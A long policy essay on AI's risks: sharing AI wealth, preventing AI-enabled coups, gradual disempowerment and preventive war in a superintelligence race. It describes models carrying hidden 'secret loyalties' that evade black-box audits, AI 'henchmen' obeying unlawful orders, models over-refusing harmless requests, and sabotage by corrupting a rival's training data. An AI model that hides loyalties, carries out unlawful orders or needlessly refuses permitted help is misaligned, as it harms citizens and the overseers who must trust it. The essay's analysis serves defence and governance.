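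Past promises between countries give little reason for confidence that they would share the wealth from AI. The UN General Assembly set a target in 1970 for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2024 they gave 0.33% on average, and only four reached the target. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they reached it two years late. COVAX, the programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half, partly because rich countries had bought up the early supply.

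A US promise to share AI wealth with poorer countries would become harder to keep as the gains grew, because the sum owed would grow with them. One per cent of US output is about $310 billion today, and would be $3.1 trillion if the economy grew tenfold. The US could more easily afford the larger sum, but each year legislators would have more money to divert to their own voters, and poorer countries would have less power to object.

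Rich countries could make the commitment more durable by transferring assets before anyone knows how much they will be worth. Suppose AI companies are worth $10 trillion and governments give 1% of the shares to a fund for the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty. The gift would cost $100 billion, or $125 per person, which is less than half of what donors spend on foreign aid in a year. If the shares rose twentyfold, each person's stake would be worth $2,500, and no donor country would need to vote again.

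Ownership isn't complete protection either. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and a country that hosts AI companies could freeze foreigners' shares in the same way. A fund would be safer if it held assets in several countries and if major powers were among its beneficiaries.

Poorer countries can do some of this without waiting for donors. Their governments can buy shares in listed AI and chip companies, as Norway's fund does, though they would lose money if the shares fell. They can also tax AI services sold to their citizens, if they can withstand pressure from the companies' home governments. Canada abandoned its tax on digital services in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and most countries have less bargaining power than Canada.

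### When the state no longer needs its citizens' taxes

People in rich countries, too, might one day depend on payments from a state that gets nothing from them in return. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI would weaken society's incentive to care about people. Governments now have a financial reason to educate their citizens and keep them healthy, because this makes workers more productive and raises tax revenue. Workers also have leverage because they can strike.

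Trammell and Ho trace part of the growth of democracy and welfare to this dependence. Industry needed literate workers and brought them together in cities, where they could organise. But they think the pessimistic conclusion may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people who do not work, a point Bruenig also makes.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the people who pay for pensions have their own reasons to keep the system. Pensioners have working children who vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. The owners of automated companies would not expect to need a basic income. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that countries might redistribute less, although in a very rich world even a little redistribution and charity might let the poor live extremely well.

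Oil states offer some evidence about how governments behave when they do not rely on their citizens' taxes. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kuwait also has a large oil fund and supports its citizens generously, but in 2024 its emir suspended parliament for up to four years while the benefits continued. If Norway remained democratic because its democracy came before its oil, countries should secure their political rights before AI revenue replaces taxes.

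Trammell and Ho's most radical option would give citizens physical control over some machines. Each person would own equipment with a switch that could shut it down or destroy it, so people could stop production as workers do in a strike. They offer it mainly to illustrate what full control would mean, and admit it would be immensely risky if done badly. A hacker or foreign enemy who took over the switches could disable the whole economy.

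The income would be safer if it came from several sources. People might receive a third from taxes, a third from a public wealth fund and a third from shares in their own names. If a legislature cut the tax-funded payment, people would still have the other two. A government that wanted to stop all three would have to change the tax law, break the fund's rules and confiscate private property. Alaska's constitution protects only the principal of its fund, but a constitution could protect the dividend too. These protections would not stop rulers who could ignore the courts.

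## Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power

Rulers who ignore the courts still need other people to carry out their orders, and any of those people can refuse. Soldiers have to arrest opponents, officials have to release money, and workers have to keep the electricity on.

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Officials ignored his instructions, the central bank would not pay him, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but many soldiers held back from removing the legislators. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted to end martial law.

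Rulers need many people to cooperate with them, and AI could remove this check. If a government's drones, surveillance and tax offices all ran on obedient software, a ruler would need only the few people who instruct the software. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) notes that earlier expansions of presidential power still ran into human limits. AI eliminates those limits.

People's refusal to follow orders does not always protect democracy. When Wolfgang Kapp's troops attempted a coup in 1920, the regular German army refused to defend the elected government. AI soldiers that followed the government's orders would have protected it better. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI is dangerous when the AI will carry out unlawful orders or obey someone with no right to command it.

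### Three conditions for an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought identify three conditions that would make it easier for a few people to seize power. One is that the AI systems in an army, ministry or company are loyal to its leader personally. This can happen openly, because software normally does what the person in charge of it asks. A president who replaced officers with such systems would have an army that followed orders without checking whether they were legal.

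An AI system could also be built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. It would behave normally for everyone else until it had a chance to help that person or group. Because companies use their models to build later ones, a secret loyalty might spread to systems that no human had tampered with.

The remaining condition is exclusive access to the strongest systems. An intelligence explosion would make this more dangerous because a lead of a few months would cover much more progress. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead of its rivals by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

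No single safeguard deals with all three. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders achieves little if someone has secretly trained it to make exceptions. Even an honest model gives a faction a great advantage if nobody else has a comparable model.

### How likely a seizure is

Power is still spread fairly widely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. However, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

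In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment in time, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Control here means that the group can choose civilisation's long-run direction and cannot be removed from power. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions would be met would put the overall probability at about 12%.

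The two most likely routes involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which Torges considers 2% to 10% likely. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders have a combined probability of about 8%, kept down mainly by a government's ability to see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. Torges also includes a route that earlier work left out, in which the leaders of the most powerful states agree to share control among themselves.

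Torges set these ranges partly by intuition and partly with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, then added their midpoints to get the total. The estimates for almost every route depend on a guess that there is a 70% chance of a single country gaining a decisive advantage over the others. If that chance were 35%, the total would fall to roughly 12%.

The comparison between routes is more reliable than the total, because a guess that affects nearly all of them equally does not change their order. About two thirds of Torges's total involves a head of government. All three AI regulation proposals before the US Congress would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Because that department answers to the president, the regulator could restrain a company but would be badly placed to restrain a president working with one.

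### Who would have to act, and when

The table lists six safeguards. Most of their deadlines depend on what AI is doing rather than on a date, because nobody knows how fast the transition will be.

| Safeguard | Who must adopt it | By when | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The legislature, as a condition of government use | Before AI agents replace officials or soldiers | Independent testers give the systems unlawful orders in realistic exercises |
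| Published rules of behaviour | AI companies, ministries and armed forces | Before they sign their next contracts | Inspectors compare what each system does with its rules |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI companies, using auditors who answer to the legislature | Before a model enters government or helps train its successor | A second team repeats a sample of the audits |
| Consent from several parties | Companies for changes to models, governments for military use | Before AI does most of a company's research | Outside inspectors read logs that the operator cannot alter |
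| Access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties | The legislature, through contracts with companies | Now, since companies already use models before releasing them | Each institution runs the same tasks and compares the results |
| Whistleblower protection | The legislature | Now, while people still do most of the sensitive work | Courts hear complaints, and legislators review how employers treated those who reported |

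### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should obey their users only within the law. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it. A henchman might obey most laws most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. In one scenario, set in 2032, a team of military AI agents carries out a president's secret order to kill an election rival.

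The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) evaluates the idea in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and finds an analogy in Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality. The proposal would also require anyone using an agent in high-stakes government work to demonstrate first that it follows the law. *Law-Following AI* favours this over relying on punishment afterwards, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

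The Institute for Law & AI argues that law has practical advantages over morality as a standard for AI, because it comes from a small set of recognised sources and courts can settle disputes about what it means. An article in Lawfare would require AI to obey only a core of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law, that protect basic interests, legal rights and political institutions.

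A leader who is seizing power will often try to control the institutions that make and interpret the law. A compliant legislature can pass new laws, and government lawyers can declare almost anything legal. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department approved waterboarding, and the department withdrew their main memo two years later. An AI system that deferred to those lawyers would have cooperated with waterboarding in the meantime. Government AI systems should follow the courts when the courts and the executive disagree, and should never rely solely on legal advice from whoever gave the order.

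An official could also get around the safeguard by hiding what an order is for. An agent that compiles a list of addresses cannot easily tell whether the government wants it for a census or for mass arrests. So some people with the authority to stop an operation need to see all of it, even if every agent involved follows the law.

Systems that follow rules too rigidly can also cause harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families on requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined in 75% of their responses, even though the requests involved nothing dangerous. Models like these would give little help to a dissident living under an unlawful government. This is a good reason to focus the duty to follow the law on agents that exercise state power, where O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest. They would also let agents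 take some legal risks, as human officials do when the law is unclear.

### Rules of behaviour that the public can read

Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. The company told *TIME* that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. The public therefore cannot read the rules for the systems that would matter most in a coup.

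One company's rules provide little protection, as a dispute in 2026 showed. Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because it feared the Pentagon might use them for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. In August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). A narrower case was still pending, and the government was expected to fight the ruling.

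The judgment protects a company's right to refuse, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the court's order still lets the military drop Claude and choose another supplier. A legislature could prevent officials from shopping around for a supplier that won't refuse by setting the same minimum rules for every AI system the government uses, including any it builds itself.

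Publishing basic prohibitions on military AI would not tell enemies what the systems can do. Publishing detailed operating instructions might, and armed forces may object to published rules for that reason. But an enemy gains nothing from learning that American military AI will not interfere in American elections. The easiest way to evade published rules is to add secret exceptions or run a special version that the rules don't cover, so inspectors with security clearance need to examine the systems actually in use.

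### Audits for secret loyalties

More than 60% of US federal employees use AI every day, according to *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A secret loyalty in a widely used model could therefore affect many agencies at once.

Audits cannot yet rule out that an AI model has a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors with only outside access to a model mostly missed its loyalty, while checks of the training data worked better. If there is a 5% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and an audit would catch one in five such loyalties, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%. An audit that caught four in five would lower it to about 1%. Companies should therefore keep complete training records and open them to auditors.

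Who employs the auditors matters as much as their methods. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the executive branch has every reason to check AI models for loyalties to an AI company or a foreign state, but none to check for loyalties to itself. Every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive, and no independent third party checks the models for loyalty to it. AI companies have little incentive to complain. The essay also points out that the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, worth up to $200 million each.

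A pledge that company executives and President Trump signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 does not fill this gap. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

*AI Integrity* recommends that US government research agencies such as DARPA, which funds military research, start new programmes to study how to detect subverted models. Better methods would help everyone, but DARPA is also part of the executive branch. Congress could assign the audits to the Government Accountability Office, which works for the legislature, and hire technical staff for it.

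A company could pass an audit and then change the model. Auditors should record a digital fingerprint of the version they examined, so that anyone with access to the running system can check that it is the same one. Any later change would require a new audit, or at least a review of what had changed.

### Consent from several parties

In the United States, a crew can launch a nuclear missile only if more than one officer takes part, but the president can order a launch alone. A similar rule for AI, requiring more than one person to take part, would need to bind the people at the top, since they are most able to seize power.

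The rule should cover the few decisions that would make a coup much easier, such as removing a model's safeguards, running a large secret research project, or using AI-controlled forces inside the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup, and that armed forces buy their systems from several suppliers.

Requiring more people to consent reduces the danger of abuse but makes it harder to act in an emergency. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to approve an abuse and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency.

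| Keys needed | Chance that an abuse gets approval | Chance that a genuine request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three keys keep both risks below 1% only if the holders decide independently. If a president appoints all five holders, they may all approve the same abuse, and the extra keys add almost no protection. Instead, the courts, the opposition in the legislature, the regulator and the company could each choose a holder. A president might still get around them by dismissing holders or declaring an emergency, so holders should have fixed terms, and emergency powers should not suspend the three-key rule.

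### Access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties

A court with only human clerks can't properly review a government whose AI drafts hundreds of orders a day. Judges and legislators need AI systems about as good as the executive's to find unlawful orders among the routine ones. Opposition parties need them too, to scrutinise legislation and check claims about elections.

Institutions that use a model with the same name may still have unequal access. A supplier could give the courts an older version, or so little computing power that the same version runs slowly. Contracts should therefore specify how soon each institution gets a new model and how much it can use it. The operator should also be unable to read an opposition party's questions, because an official could pressure the operator to share them and so learn the party's plans.

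Some of these users will misbehave too. An opposition party might use a powerful model to spread lies or break into its rivals' computers. The party's agents should also have to follow the law, and courts rather than ministers should decide whether to withdraw its access.

### Whistleblower protection

People inside a project may be the only ones who know that someone has broken these rules. The chance that one of them will speak up depends heavily on how many of them know. If each person who knows about a plot independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person reports it is about 99% when 500 people know, 39% when 50 know, and 10% when 10 know.

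Automation therefore weakens this safeguard just as seizing power becomes easier. A leader who once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a handful, chosen for their loyalty. Legislatures should protect whistleblowers while many people still do this work, and could require companies to keep a minimum number of staff with full access to the most sensitive projects.

Existing whistleblower protections have large gaps. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and a plan to help a politician stay in office might not count as a catastrophic danger. Staff on secret government projects need a lawful way to report to legislators from more than one party, because a report that goes only to the head of the agency may reach the person it accuses.

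Employers can also use financial pressure to keep people silent. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could cost former employees their shares in the company if they criticised it. The company dropped those terms after journalists reported them. A law could void such terms whenever someone reports an abuse of power, and provide funding for the person's legal defence.

### How far to spread access

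*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful AI with several independent parties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, within and across countries, and spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies. But every additional party with full access to a powerful model could use it to design a weapon, or let someone steal it.

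A simple calculation shows how the two dangers change. Suppose that a group can seize power only if every organisation with full access cooperates, and that each organisation has a 30% chance of cooperating and a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse or theft.

| Organisations with full access | Chance that all join a seizure | Chance of a catastrophe from misuse | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
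| 1 | 30% | 0.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 39% | 39% |

On these assumptions, the best number of independent organisations is five. It would rise only to eight even if misuse were 50 times less likely. The first few organisations remove most of the danger of domination, and after that each new one mainly adds to the danger of misuse.

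The numbers are invented, and independence is the most doubtful assumption. Five companies in one country may all give in to the same president, so five organisations under different governments would provide more protection than twenty under one. The table also treats both disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than a terrorist attack would accept more misuse to prevent a dictatorship.

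AI companies could offer many institutions a monitored service that refuses dangerous requests, such as designing viruses. A court, for example, needs a model that is excellent at law and administration, but it doesn't need help with those requests. Companies could reserve unrestricted versions for a few organisations that need several parties' consent to use them. Publishing a model for anyone to download prevents exclusive control most thoroughly, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

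### One central project or several competing ones

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. The same year, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that start-ups could not safely control superintelligence. He expected the government to take charge.

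Supporters of a single project think it could better protect its models from foreign spies, because it would have fewer sites to defend and help from intelligence agencies. With no domestic rival close behind, it could also pause when a test went badly. The law could set out its powers and duties, whereas a company's leaders answer mainly to its board and investors.

The same arrangement would bring soldiers, police and the strongest AI under one chain of command. This resembles one of the two routes to a takeover that Torges considers most likely, in which a head of government works with a leading company. Nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to detect a secret loyalty or oppose a takeover. Mainly for this reason, Hadshar and Davidson concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising would probably do more harm than good. *AI-Enabled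 Coups* advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Competing projects provide some protection, but they also pressure each other to cut corners, and each one is another target for thieves. During an intelligence explosion, the leader could also pull so far ahead that its rivals were no longer a check on it. A government that relies on competition would need a rule against long leads, such as one requiring a company with a much stronger model to give rivals or public institutions access to it within a few weeks.

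A few projects with different owners, all under the same security and audit rules, seem better than either a single project or many. This arrangement keeps some benefits of competition without spreading the most dangerous capabilities widely. The case for merging the projects would become much stronger if thieves repeatedly stole models, or if competition led companies to ignore failed safety tests. Even then, the safeguards should be in place before the merger, because the head of the merged project could block them afterwards.

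### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. As AI becomes a cheaper and better replacement, decision-makers face pressure to use fewer people, and competitors displace those who resist.

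Suppose firms run by AI make up 5% of the economy and grow by 50% a year, while firms run by people grow by 2%. In less than eight years the AI-run firms would make up more than half of the economy, even though the human-run firms had kept growing. The same could happen to ministries that compete for budgets, or to writers and musicians who compete for an audience.

Elections and consumer choice might not reverse the process, because a loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others. If voters tried to protect human jobs, for example, companies that profit from automation could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion, and the resulting laws would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human influence. Torges leaves such cases out of the 23%, so this would be an additional danger.

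The safeguards against coups would do little to prevent a ministry from legally replacing its staff with AI. An AI that refuses unlawful orders would have no reason to refuse, because the replacement is legal, and an auditor checking the AI for secret loyalties would find none.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out how people would respond. The feedback in them only makes matters worse, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and different political systems adopt technology at different speeds. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting advanced AI, before the technology arrives.

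Jedlička is probably right that societies would resist gradually losing power. The open letter from AI company staff and the bills before Congress are early reactions. But such reactions can fail or do harm. Frightened voters might support a strongman who promised to control AI, which would replace the danger of a gradual loss of power with that of a sudden seizure. Jedlička expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

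Timing also matters more than the critique implies. If people react only after AI has replaced most workers, and capital ownership is very unequal, strikes and boycotts will have little effect. A fast transition shortens the period in which resistance could succeed, even if it also makes the danger easier to notice.

Legislatures could use that period to decide which powers people must keep, such as convicting defendants, declaring war and changing election law. They would then need to check that officials were still making these decisions themselves. Each year, officials could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations. If their decisions often differed from the AI's recommendations in the sample but almost never in ordinary work, they would have stopped exercising their own judgement.

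## Preventing war between states racing for superintelligence

Even if a country keeps its own rulers in check, a rival that fears its future power may attack it. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914 German leaders accepted a serious risk of a European war partly because Russia's army was growing and they thought their own position would get worse. A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first could reason the same way, with much less time to think.

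### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they might fail even if they understand each other perfectly. A rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and nobody can hold it to an earlier promise not to. The weakening state may therefore fight now to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

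In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. The rising state would win a war with probability *p₁* now and *p₂* from the next period on, and the winner takes everything from then on. War costs the weakening state *c*, measured in one period's stakes. It values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is below 1. Fighting now is therefore worth:

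(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c

If the weakening state waits, the rising state can at most give it the whole stake this period. After that, the rising state will leave it only just enough to make war not worth fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ × [(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

Fighting is the better choice when:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two sides are now evenly matched, so *p₁* is 0.5. All present and future stakes are then worth 10 in total. If the rival's chance of winning is about to jump to 58%, attacking is better than waiting unless the cost of war, *c*, exceeds 2.2. For a jump to 60%, the threshold is 4. The formula doesn't apply to larger jumps, because the rival cannot demand more than everything. Attacking is then worth 5 − *c* and waiting is worth 1, so the threshold stays at 4.

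If the rival rises from 50% to 90% in eight steps of five percentage points, no step creates a motive for war, even if war costs nothing, because the rising state can compensate the declining state for each small loss with immediate concessions. The speed of the shift therefore matters more than its size, which is a reason to slow AI development even for someone who thinks alignment is easy. This result depends on how much leaders value the future. If δ were 0.95, the first step would already justify any war that cost less than 9, out of total stakes of 20. Patient leaders have more reason to attack because they care more about the years in which they will be weak.

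A full nuclear war would do almost any country more harm than a 4 on this scale. Sabotage or a limited strike does far less harm, at least at first, so a major war would most likely start as a limited attack that escalates.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both sides know exactly how power is about to shift. In a race for superintelligence they would be guessing, and a wrong guess could start a war. Suppose war causes a loss of 2 and a government suspects that its rival's chance of winning is about to jump from 50% to at least 80%. With δ at 0.9, attacking looks better to the government once it thinks the jump is more than 26% likely, even if the rival concedes everything it can today and no jump is actually coming.

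Fearon treats hidden information as a separate cause of war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better military intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not tell Russia how strong it was, because Russia would not have believed the claim and the details would have given away Japan's plans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, expects the same difficulty with AI. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs.

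If whoever launches the first cyberattack is much more likely to win, each side also has to worry that the other will attack first. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars and first strikes of this kind come from the same basic mechanism.

The model's omissions make it too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. It treats getting nothing as the worst outcome, but leaders who feared being conquered, or feared that a rival would lose control of its AI, might accept a far more destructive war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a country with human-level AI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost, and might fail. Fearon himself doubts that the fear of decline alone caused war in 1914. That fear made German leaders more willing to run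 risks in a crisis that had other causes.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading powers are already close to a standoff, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that built superintelligence would have other states at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that knows this has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

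One proposed escalation ladder starts with spying on a rival's AI project. The next step is covert sabotage, such as using hackers or blackmailed employees to corrupt the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. States could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, fire missiles at it, or threaten other targets. Defending against all of this would be very hard. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars, and give rivals years to sabotage the construction.

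This kind of deterrence requires a shared understanding of the situation, but no treaty and very little trust. Hendrycks and colleagues propose strengthening it by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, placing data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. They do not want the standoff to last for ever. The threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections, because a project that lets inspectors in is less likely to be attacked.

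### Restraint, assurance and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps rather than one sudden leap, and in some fields long before others. He also argues that scientific advances will take years to become weapons or products. If he is right, a preventive attack makes little sense.

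Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to show restraint in how they use new capabilities. Each would also need good intelligence about the other's progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The plan centres on resilience, which means that each country would disperse and protect its AI infrastructure, secure its power grid and other vital systems, and keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. Mazarr points out that the ability to retaliate kept the nuclear peace. MAIM relies instead on a standing threat to strike first.

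*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what the United States could do if its adversaries expect it to gain a decisive advantage. It may be enough to reassure them that the United States would not trample their interests, so that war looks like the worse option even if some fear remains.

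Mazarr's plan and forecast are both weakest on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He accepts that leaders might panic if one dramatic threshold appeared, and an intelligence explosion could be such a threshold. Most of his measures would still be worth having, because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to launch one.

### A decisive lead or a verified agreement

Other strategists want one side to stay so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A large lead could also give a careful developer time to test its systems.

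Fearon's model gives this view some support, because a state that would probably lose a war has little to gain by starting one. With δ at 0.9, the highest cost at which war could be worth fighting is 4 if the leader has an even chance of winning, 2 if its chance is 70%, and zero if it is 90%. The danger is greatest while the leader is still gaining its advantage and the weaker side can still do serious damage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an American crash programme in the desert would be easy to spot by satellite, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

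A verified agreement would prevent a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Each government would limit its most dangerous research and let the other check its compliance. These checks would also correct false suspicions. AI 2040: Plan A sets out such an agreement in detail. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any moratorium without verification to fail, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

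The four proposals rest on different beliefs:

| Proposal | Can rivals see each other's progress? | Would sabotage stay limited? | Does it depend on the winner's promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | Yes, well enough to choose a target | Yes, if both sides know the ladder | No, because nobody is allowed to win |
| Restraint and resilience | Only roughly | No | Partly |
| Decisive lead | The leader hopes not | The leader must be able to withstand it | Yes |
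| Verified agreement | Yes, with inspectors | It is a last resort | Not while the agreement holds |

### Whether progress is visible

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since one unknown flaw in the phones or messaging software that researchers use would expose most companies' projects. Mazarr replies that a state can know a lot about a rival's project without knowing when it becomes dangerous. There is no obvious threshold between an ordinary model and one worth starting a war over, so each side would study the other with growing paranoia.

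An intelligence explosion driven by software would make this harder. It needs no new buildings, so the most dangerous kind of jump in AI capabilities would be the hardest to detect by satellite. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that companies currently make little effort to hide their work, and that this could change.

Better information can alarm a rival as well as calm it. In the example above, a government that puts the chance of a jump at 40% would attack, but it would not if inspections convinced it that the chance was only 10%. If the jump were real, however, inspections would raise its estimate to nearly 100%, so it would still attack. Transparency therefore prevents wars that start from mistakes. When the fear is justified, only an agreement to slow down or a believable promise to share removes the motive to attack.

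### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. No war followed, but the attack did little more than delay Iran's enrichment program. Iran replaced the machines and later enriched far more uranium than before.

A delay might be worth more in an AI race, because during an intelligence explosion even three months of disruption might be enough for a rival to catch up. Mowshowitz doubts that saboteurs could count on even a few months of delay, because AI systems will do more of the work and check more of it for errors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies become good at stopping hackers and spies, missiles will be the only threat left and deterrence will become dangerously unstable.

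Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so neither would believe the other's threat to do so. Governments have also often failed to carry out such threats. North Korea built nuclear weapons, correctly expecting that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another flaw. A state that launches a nuclear first strike still expects retaliation, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race as a contest in which the loser cannot retaliate, because the winner dominates it in every field. A government close to success might therefore respond to a threat by speeding up, hoping to finish before the attack comes. Threatening sabotage looks useful for gaining time to negotiate, but it is a poor policy to rely on for years.

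### Whether the winner's promises can bind

A winner that could bind itself would not need to promise much. If the rivals were evenly matched and δ were 0.9, guaranteeing the loser a fixed 33% of the stakes forever would make a war that cost 1 not worth fighting. If war cost 2, 22% would be enough, close to the 20% that the loser gets in the 80/20 bargain.

Written security guarantees have a bad record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Other countries can at least impose sanctions when a state breaks an ordinary promise, but the LessWrong essay argues that no outside pressure could restrain a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence. It puts the chance that a lone developer would gain such an advantage above 50%.

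The essay suggests two ways to make promises more believable. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. A superintelligence could also refuse to help its own country disempower others. The second idea is more promising, but other countries would have to check the system for secret loyalties, and audits cannot yet rule those out.

Fearon describes an older solution, in which the rising state gives away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. The modern equivalent would be to transfer computing power, shares in AI companies or access to models before the race ends, while the recipient can still object if the transfer stops.

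### Checking that others comply

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. States would be at least as tempted to break an AI treaty. Two reports from July 2025 examine whether states could check compliance with one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative new technology.

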